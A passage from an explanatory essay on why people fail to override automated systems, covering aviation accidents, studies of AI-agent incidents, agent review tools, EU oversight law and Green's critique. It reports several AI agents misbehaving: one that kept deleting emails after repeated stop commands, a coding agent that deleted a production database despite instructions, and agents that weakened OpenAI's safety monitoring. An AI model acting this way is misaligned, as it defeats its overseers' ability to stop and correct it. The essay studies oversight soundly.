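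| The action is finished before the person can react | The filter permanently deletes the invoice while the manager is opening the junk folder |
| The person wrongly believes they have taken control | The manager turns off the filter in the mail program, unaware that a second one is running on the server |

Checking the mail an hour later would reveal any of these failures, but by then the deleted invoice would be gone. Repeating the override would work only if the phone had reconnected.

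Some of the best evidence on failed overrides comes from aviation, because flight recorders store both what the crew did and how the aircraft responded.

### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds, during which the crew pushed against an autopilot that was set to climb.

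To lower an aircraft's nose, a pilot pushes the control wheel forward. This moves the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the tail. They are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that can also tilt. Pilots or the autopilot "trim" the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling the wheel. One degree of stabiliser tilt has a much greater effect than one degree of elevator movement. On this aircraft, a pilot who pushed hard enough could take control of the elevators from the autopilot, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser.

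| Seconds since the first mistake | What the crew did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggered the go lever by mistake | Gained thrust and rose above the landing path |
| 7 | Captain told the first officer to "disengage it" | Stayed in go-around mode |
| 13 | One of the pilots switched on both autopilots | Began tilting the stabiliser to raise the nose |
| 15 to 34 | First officer kept pushing the wheel and tried the trim switch three times | Moved the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit |
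| 44 | First officer switched off the autopilots | Left the stabiliser where it was |
| 52 | Crew continued the approach | Added thrust automatically to prevent a stall, which raised the nose further |
| 58 | Captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward | Stopped descending and began to climb |
| 66 | Captain gave up the landing and added thrust | Climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled |
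| 100 | Crew were trying to recover | Hit the ground |

The go lever starts a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The first officer was flying by hand and may have caught the lever while adjusting the thrust. Both pilots knew at once what had happened but still wanted to land.

The crew's commands failed for different reasons. The trim switch could not move the stabiliser while an autopilot was on. The order to disengage go-around mode failed because the crew could not cancel that mode by going straight to landing mode. They first had to select other modes for both the aircraft's vertical path and its direction, and the investigators think they tried only the landing-mode button.

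Pushing the wheel did move the elevators, but the autopilot tilted the stabiliser further the other way. For a few seconds the two roughly cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, which made the conflict harder to notice.

Switching off the autopilots worked, but it did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position. Two seconds later, the first officer reported that he still could not push the nose down. After the captain took over, he used the trim switch only intermittently, so it seems that he still did not know where the stabiliser was.

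### What the crew and Airbus expected

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considers three possible reasons why the captain repeatedly told the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on. He may have believed that the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode. Or his experience of flying the Boeing 747 may have led him to think that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. The A300 could have encouraged this belief, because it let pilots help the autopilot by hand as it joined a landing path.

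If the captain didn't know the autopilots were on, he had no expectation about how they would respond. The other two explanations both involve assumed agreement, because he would have expected the system either to have adopted his goal already or to give way when the first officer pushed. He twice remarked that the aircraft was in go-around mode, so he was reading the display at least sometimes. But the investigators think he did not check after each instruction whether the mode had changed. Nine seconds after the autopilots went off, he asked, "I, that land mode?", which the investigators interpret as puzzlement that the aircraft was still not descending as it should.

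Airbus intended pilots to overpower the autopilot only if it malfunctioned, and its manual warned them not to do so when the autopilot was working normally. But the manual gave no criteria for when an override was appropriate. On flight 140, the autopilot was working normally in a mode the crew did not want, and a pilot could easily mistake that for a malfunction.

The crew's pushing would have disconnected the autopilot in most other modes. Pushing or pulling with a force of more than 15 kilograms disconnected it except in go-around mode and in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing, so a pilot who had learned that a hard push disconnects the autopilot would usually have been right.

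Crews had fought their autopilots in three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus offered airlines a modification, labelled "Recommended", that extended the feature to go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines decided to modify each flight-control computer when it next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. The investigators believe that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of this situation.

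Airbus had also removed a warning that might have alerted the crew. In the original design, a sound played whenever the stabiliser moved, whether the pilots or the autopilot were moving it. After British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, Airbus silenced the sound whenever the autopilot was in command. The crew of flight 140, in a dark cockpit, had to notice the movement from position indicators and the turning wheels on the console between them.

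The investigators found another way the display could mislead pilots, though it did not affect this flight. If a pilot in go-around mode selected a new vertical mode, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared even though part of the go-around function stayed active. The manual did not mention this. A crew that checked the display would have had good reason to believe that an override had worked when it had not.

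### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots' commands did move the stabiliser, but software soon moved it again. Boeing had added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise its nose in some conditions. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose.

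Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), MCAS first moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. The crew then used their switches to move it back to 4.7 units, less than half of the way.

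The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps out. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Each of these overrides worked for a few seconds. But the crew were reversing each MCAS movement without removing what triggered it, so they had to succeed every time. If they reversed a movement only partly, the next one was more dangerous.

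On the previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect it from both the automatic system and the pilots' electric switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, which showed him that the system would soon resume if left connected. He cut it out again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

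According to KNKT, the crew that flew the aircraft before flight 610 reported several faults after landing but did not mention using the cut-out switches. The aircraft's manual and the pilots' training did not mention MCAS. The crew of flight 610 started a checklist for disagreeing airspeed readings and did not identify the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which the procedure was to use the cut-out switches.

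Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. By then, the US aviation regulator had instructed pilots to use the cut-out switches in this situation and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The recorded data suggest that the crew did use them, after MCAS had lowered the nose twice. But the aircraft remained out of trim, as flight 140 had after its crew switched off the autopilots, so the pilots of flight 302 had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

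About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two short commands from the pilots' electric trim switches. The stabiliser responded, which suggests that somebody had reconnected the electric trim. The crew may have wanted it back to relieve the force on the column, but the cut-out switches that restored it also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

### What Boeing and the pilots expected

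When Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would promptly re-trim the aircraft and follow the procedures they had memorised. The NTSB notes that these assumptions were consistent with official guidance. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) adds that Boeing expected crews to deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds.

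Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. On the accident flights, the same sensor error also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to decide which of these problems to deal with first, whereas the pilots in the simulator had only the stabiliser to deal with.

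The assessment was also weak on repeated activations. Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS's movements were not continuous because it stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches. A pilot could have taken this as a sign that the switches had solved the problem. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing's assumptions about crews, coupled with these repeated activations, "turned out to be incorrect".

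Nobody recorded what the pilots expected the software to do. If the crew of flight 610 assumed it would agree with them, that might explain why they did not look for another solution after countering the first movement or two. It does not explain the rest of the flight well, because they could hardly have believed their override had worked while the software was lowering the nose every 18 seconds. They knew the override kept failing, but apparently did not know why or how to stop it. It is more plausible that the captain of flight 140 did not realise the system was still working against him.

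Investigators have disagreed about how much the crew's response contributed to the second accident. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause in their final report, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2023) objected that they had paid too little attention to human performance. These positions are compatible, because a different crew response can save an aircraft even when the system is badly designed, as happened on the flight before Lion Air 610.

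Boeing later changed MCAS so that the pilots' override would last. Boeing said the software would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counter with the control column.

### How often do people fail to stop an AI agent?

Few AI agents leave a public record as complete as an aircraft's, so researchers rely largely on news reports and users' own accounts. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used such sources to classify 695 incidents in which the interaction between people and an agent broke down.

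They began with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records the databases had tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They then read each record's sources and excluded 255 in which no real agent was involved, the agent had not caused any actual failure or harm, or the problem did not arise in its interaction with people.

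Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records the search had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search would have missed about 230 in all, but none of the 23 needed a new category.

Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include many chatbots and voice assistants. They rated autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where a person took part at each step, and high in 242, where the agent took the lead. They sorted the breakdowns into 12 types, four of which concern what happens after something goes wrong. One incident could involve several types.

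| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| Somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Somebody tried to intervene or hand over to a human, but this did not restore control | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody could properly undo or repair the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |

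Wang and colleagues call the 42 cases in the third row intervention or handoff failures. In these cases, somebody has recognised a problem, but an attempt to stop, override, escalate or transfer to a human "does not successfully restore human control". This category is broader than failed overrides because it includes customers who ask a chatbot for a human and never reach one. It accounts for 6% of the incidents, compared with 22% for undetected failures.

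These figures suggest that people more often miss a problem than try and fail to stop it, but the figures cannot show how often either happens in everyday use. Failures that nobody noticed and failed stops that caused no harm rarely reach a public database. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

The share of failed interventions was similar at low (5.5%) and high (7%) autonomy. A lack of time to intervene was far more common at high autonomy, when the agent took the lead (22%), than at low autonomy (1%). Autonomy may not be the only reason, because most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent and involve more capable systems.

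### Agents that carry on after a stop command

In 2026, a director of alignment at Meta was using an agent built on OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, with her own Gmail account when it began deleting her emails in bulk. She told it several times to stop, but it continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program directly, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

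She worked on making AI systems do what people intend, so inexperience with AI is an unlikely explanation. She also noticed the problem and tried to stop the agent while there were still emails to save. Her messages may not have reached the agent in time, since an agent that reads new messages only between steps cannot respond to one during a long step. Or the agent may have received them and carried on with its original task. She would not have been able to tell from her phone which had happened.

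Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control of an agent usually had to use a different means from the one they had used to instruct it. In another case, a voice assistant was playing loud music at two in the morning while its owner was away. He could not stop it from his phone, so neighbours called the police to unplug it. A stop function, which EU law will require for high-risk systems, is therefore more dependable if it does not rely on the agent to read and follow a message.

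Other incidents in the collection resemble overrides that failed for the remaining reasons. A German journalist complained about false accusations in Microsoft Copilot's answers, but the correction lasted only three days. ChatGPT addressed some users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even though they had turned off its memory and personalisation settings. Those users could reasonably have thought the settings already prevented this.

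Sometimes there is no time to override. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Patriot operators had longer, fifteen seconds, to reject a launch, and they were already watching for one. In practice, a person can prevent such a loss only by restricting the agent's permissions before it starts.

A written instruction may not be enough to restrain an automated agent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database even though he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against its other instructions. The founder may have mistaken his instructions for a firm boundary.

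An agent can also act as though its supervisor has agreed to something the supervisor never considered. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

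## What helps supervisors notice disagreement and act on it?

A supervisor who assumes that a decision aid agrees with them has no reason to look for disagreement, so a remedy must show the disagreement even when the supervisor doesn't suspect one. The supervisor must then work out which judgment is right, and the system must carry out the supervisor's decision. Some common remedies help with none of these steps and only make people take longer.

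### Judging the case first

The most direct remedy is for supervisors to write down their own decision before they see the aid's. They can then compare the two, and can no longer mistake a plausible recommendation for one they would have made themselves.

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and think before they accept advice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites two studies in which forcing functions improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. Green calls the approach promising but says it needs further evaluation.

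Judging first helps only if the supervisor then investigates the disagreements. In the earlier example, a supervisor who is right 70% of the time reviews 1,000 decisions by an aid that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the supervisor's first judgements will differ from the aid's in 340 cases. The aid is wrong in 70 of these and right in 270. Comparing the answers narrows the search for errors, because the aid is wrong in about 21% of the disputed cases, compared with 10% of all cases. But a supervisor who kept their own answer every time would correct 70 errors and introduce 270, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%.

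If each first judgement takes six minutes, 1,000 take 100 hours, which may be most of the time the aid was supposed to save. An organisation could instead ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. That would take ten hours and reveal about 34 disagreements, including seven of the aid's errors. Most errors would remain, but the supervisor would know roughly how often the aid agrees with them rather than having to assume it.

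Judging a case before seeing the aid's answer cannot expose errors that the supervisor and the aid share. It may also give people a position to defend. The caseworkers in Douglas County, who were supposed to discuss each report first, mostly explained away scores that contradicted them. Supervisors could also take a few more seconds to write down what they expect the aid to decide. If they regularly expect it to match their own answer and it often doesn't, they have direct evidence that they were assuming agreement.

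### Delays, prompts and forms

Other forcing functions make people wait before they see the advice, or confirm that they have reviewed it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, conclude from research on cognitive forcing that an interruption helps only if it makes people engage with the decision rather than producing "another habitual click". A manager who is sure that the junk-mail filter has sorted an invoice correctly will wait ten seconds and then confirm, so the delay only slows them down. A prompt at least makes the manager open the message if it asks for something found only there, such as the amount on the invoice.

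Some agencies require written reasons or a superior's approval for an override, as Allegheny County did for reports with a mandatory label. Green lists both requirements among the measures that researchers should evaluate. They may prevent some mistaken overrides, but they add work only for supervisors who disagree, even when the recommendation is wrong. Where missed overrides are the bigger problem, asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would make more sense.

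### Explanations and visible differences

Explaining an aid's recommendations does not seem to help supervisors catch more errors, although designers often hope it will. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions. In some, explanations increased people's trust even when the recommendation was wrong, or when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Another study found that people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Among the Dutch police officers, explanations had no significant effect on trust.

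One reason may be that an explanation usually shows how the aid's answer could be right, and a supervisor who assumes the aid agrees with them already believes this.

Software could instead display the supervisor's answer next to the aid's and mark where they differ. This would directly address the supervisor's assumption that the aid agrees, but the software would need either a record of the supervisor's first judgement or a standard the supervisor normally applies. The MAHALO trials came close to this by accident, because their written explanations stated the aid's target distance between aircraft. A number that supervisors can compare with their own is more useful for noticing disagreement than a general justification. However, the trials did not test whether stating the distance helped controllers catch unsafe advice.

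### Training with the system's errors

Simply telling supervisors that an aid makes mistakes has not worked well. Green, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. The students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong recommendations even though they had been told it made mistakes.

Seeing the aid fail seems to work better, as it did in the space-capsule experiment. It weakens people's belief that the aid will be right, so they check more. But they may still have no view of their own to compare with the aid's, and they may start to distrust sound advice, as happened with the parents who saw a chatbot's more bizarre mistakes. Westin's proposal to make an aid match its controller less closely over time would also give people practice at disagreeing with it, but it has not been tested.

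Supervisors may see too few real errors to learn much from them. If an aid is wrong once in 200 cases and a supervisor reviews 20 cases a day, a real error comes up about once every ten working days, and the supervisor may never find out that it was an error. An organisation could plant one error a day and withdraw it before it took effect. If the supervisor caught 12 out of 20 planted errors, the organisation could estimate how often that person fails to override an error, which it cannot do from a log of accepted decisions. But errors would be about ten times as common as in normal work, so supervisors might start to override too much. The estimate would also be misleading if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

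Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Even good training doesn't remove this problem. Green argues that it is harder for people to evaluate an algorithm's prediction than to make their own.

### Personal accountability

People who must answer for a decision have a reason to check it. This is consistent with the correlation between off-loaded responsibility and errors in Skitka's simulator, though that correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

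How supervisors respond to an aid depends heavily on what they are held accountable for. Those who must explain how they reached a decision have to gather evidence, whatever the aid recommended. Those who expect blame only if something goes visibly wrong may find it safer to follow the aid, as bail judges did more often just before elections. Neither kind of accountability shows supervisors where they disagree with the aid, so those who are certain that it has decided as they would have will take responsibility for its decision without hesitating.

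Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Green describes the first known arrest in the United States caused by faulty facial recognition, in which Detroit police relied on a match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The investigators should have checked the match, but other people had chosen to give them a tool that the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

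### Reviewing an AI agent's finished work

People who hand a task to an AI agent often want to do something else while it works, so they have to review a long record afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make that review easier. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

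In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could watch it, edit its plan or take over the browser. Together, person and agent got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online basket, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them then reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

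The agent had recorded its steps, but participants found the record long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would not bring guests.

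| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". This is an easily overlooked form of assumed agreement. The participant saw that the agent's method matched their own and inferred that the result must be right, although the agent had carried out a step incorrectly. Another participant used the same comparison more effectively, checking again whenever the agent took a different path from the one they would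 have taken. That check still misses mistakes the agent makes while following a familiar method.

The third study tested a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

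| Measure | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary record. Their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they had wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the study was so small that the true difference could be zero.

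The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure of it when it was wrong. With the new display, they were about equally sure whether it was right or wrong, so feeling unsure was no longer a sign that the answer might be wrong. This result is also uncertain, because it is based on 11 missed errors with each display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks next to each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers added these by hand based on the agent's own account, so requirements it wrongly reported as met also got check marks. The check marks probably work against the other half of the display, the list of assumptions, because they reassure users that the agent has done what they wanted, while the list shows where it made choices they might have made differently. Three participants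 disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them.

The experiment may understate how much the display could help in ordinary use. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the results with and without the display more similar. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### What the system itself can do

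The system could do much of the work of finding disagreements. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to delete duplicate invoices, and it finds two from the same supplier for the same amount, dated a month apart. If the agent reports only that it has removed the duplicates, the manager will assume it used the same definition of "duplicate" as they would. The agent would do better to explain, before deleting anything, that it is treating the later invoice as a copy because the amounts match, and that this would be wrong if the supplier charges monthly. The manager can then settle the question in seconds without reading the agent's full record.

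Participants in the first Magentic-UI study welcomed such questions and wanted more of them, preferably in a single interruption. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that a question about every decision would overburden users, and leave open which decisions warrant one. A sensible rule would be for the agent to ask when a different answer would change the result and the step cannot easily be undone, and to list its other assumptions alongside the finished work. But an agent can raise only the assumptions it has identified, so it will not ask whether a supplier charges monthly if it has not identified that possibility.

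Shi and DiFranzo argue that an agent should pause before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, when it is very uncertain, or when its action affects somebody other than its user, rather than asking constantly. For example, it should request approval before a payment goes out. When Magentic-UI paused, users could only accept or reject its suggestion, and several wanted to be able to propose an alternative.

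Published descriptions of agents give few details about such controls. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the document clearly described | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses its tools | 40 |
| How the system records and monitors its actions | 37 |
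| Where the agent stops for a check | 6 |
| How somebody independent of the agent checks its work | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

The researchers chose documents for their technical detail, so these are not typical of the field. Products may also have controls that nobody has described publicly. Still, a buyer who relied on such documents would learn much more about how an agent records a mistake than about how to stop one.

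Finally, the system has to comply when its supervisor overrules it. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both address this in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during the current period of AI development. In a 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result. Its announcement of the Model Spec also says that models should clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. Under OpenAI's rules, then, an assistant may object but should then do as it is told, within limits.

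In OpenAI's chain of command, OpenAI's instructions rank above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. A user's override can therefore fail because a higher-ranking instruction forbids it, much as a mail server rule can block the manager's setting. The user will find out only if the agent reports that it has not complied.

An agent can also comply with an order without agreeing with it. If it gives up a correct answer under pressure, as the ordinary model in Naveed and Fain's study often did, the supervisor loses the only warning that the override is a mistake. It would be more useful for the agent to move the suspicious invoice back to the inbox as instructed, say that it still thinks the invoice is fraudulent, and confirm that the move worked. These documents describe how developers intend agents to behave, but agents can behave differently, as those that weakened OpenAI's safety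 monitoring did.

### The duty of human oversight in EU law

European law will soon require some of these measures. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, providers must supply high-risk systems so that overseers can override and stop them, understand their capacities and limits, monitor them for malfunctions, interpret their output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

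The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. Working in pairs did not help Skitka's students, who were watching the same flight together. Two people who check separately may do better, unless they both make the same mistake.

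None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the administration of justice and education, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as those covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A risk score that a European court already uses could therefore be exempt until 2030.

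Companies also lack official technical standards for meeting it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest part of the duty, given the evidence that people still rely too much on automation after being explicitly told to verify it. A supervisor can know all about the bias and still believe that the aid has decided this case as they would. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it does not set a share of errors they must catch or require anyone to plant errors and count how many are caught.

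Many AI agents may fall outside the duty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that tidies a private inbox, for example, probably would not be high-risk. Gardhouse et al. also think the oversight rules are a poor fit for systems that people buy so they can do less supervising.

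### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green doubts that rules of this kind protect anyone. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. He used the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act because the final version did not yet exist. Some of the policies restrict decisions based solely on an algorithm, some emphasise that officials may depart from it, and some demand "meaningful" oversight.

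His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and give too much weight to whatever the algorithm measures. His second objection is that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. When the tool causes harm, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

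Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

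Green proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish a written case that the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that people can oversee it and that decisions improve. Developers would test it first on members of the public in a laboratory, then on the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the case, and the agency would monitor overrides after adoption. He models the approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

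Green's proposal would still allow governments to use algorithms. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave the decision to people. In cases between these two, people would decide by default, with help from an algorithm only if rigorous research showed a benefit.

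The best reply to Green is that his general claim is too strong, because people can sometimes oversee an algorithm. He notes that Allegheny County's hotline staff overrode many wrong scores, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight by some unknown amount. A later randomised trial by Grimon and Mills provides stronger evidence. Social workers who could see a risk score and overrule it protected children better than those without the score. They had information about the current report that the algorithm lacked, and oversight is much more likely to work in such conditions than when a person has only the same data as the machine and is worse at using it.

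Green could answer that even perfect oversight would not justify a system that violates people's rights, and might make such a system harder to oppose. That is true, but it is an argument about which systems to ban, and we would still need to decide how to supervise the rest.

The reply also weakens his proposal less than his diagnosis. If oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency has more reason to find out whether it works there before relying on it. Laboratory tests may not be enough, because the social workers' advantage came from real reports and what they knew about them. The trial that produced the best evidence for human oversight used the score on real families, so a rule that forbade any use before proof would need an exception for such trials.
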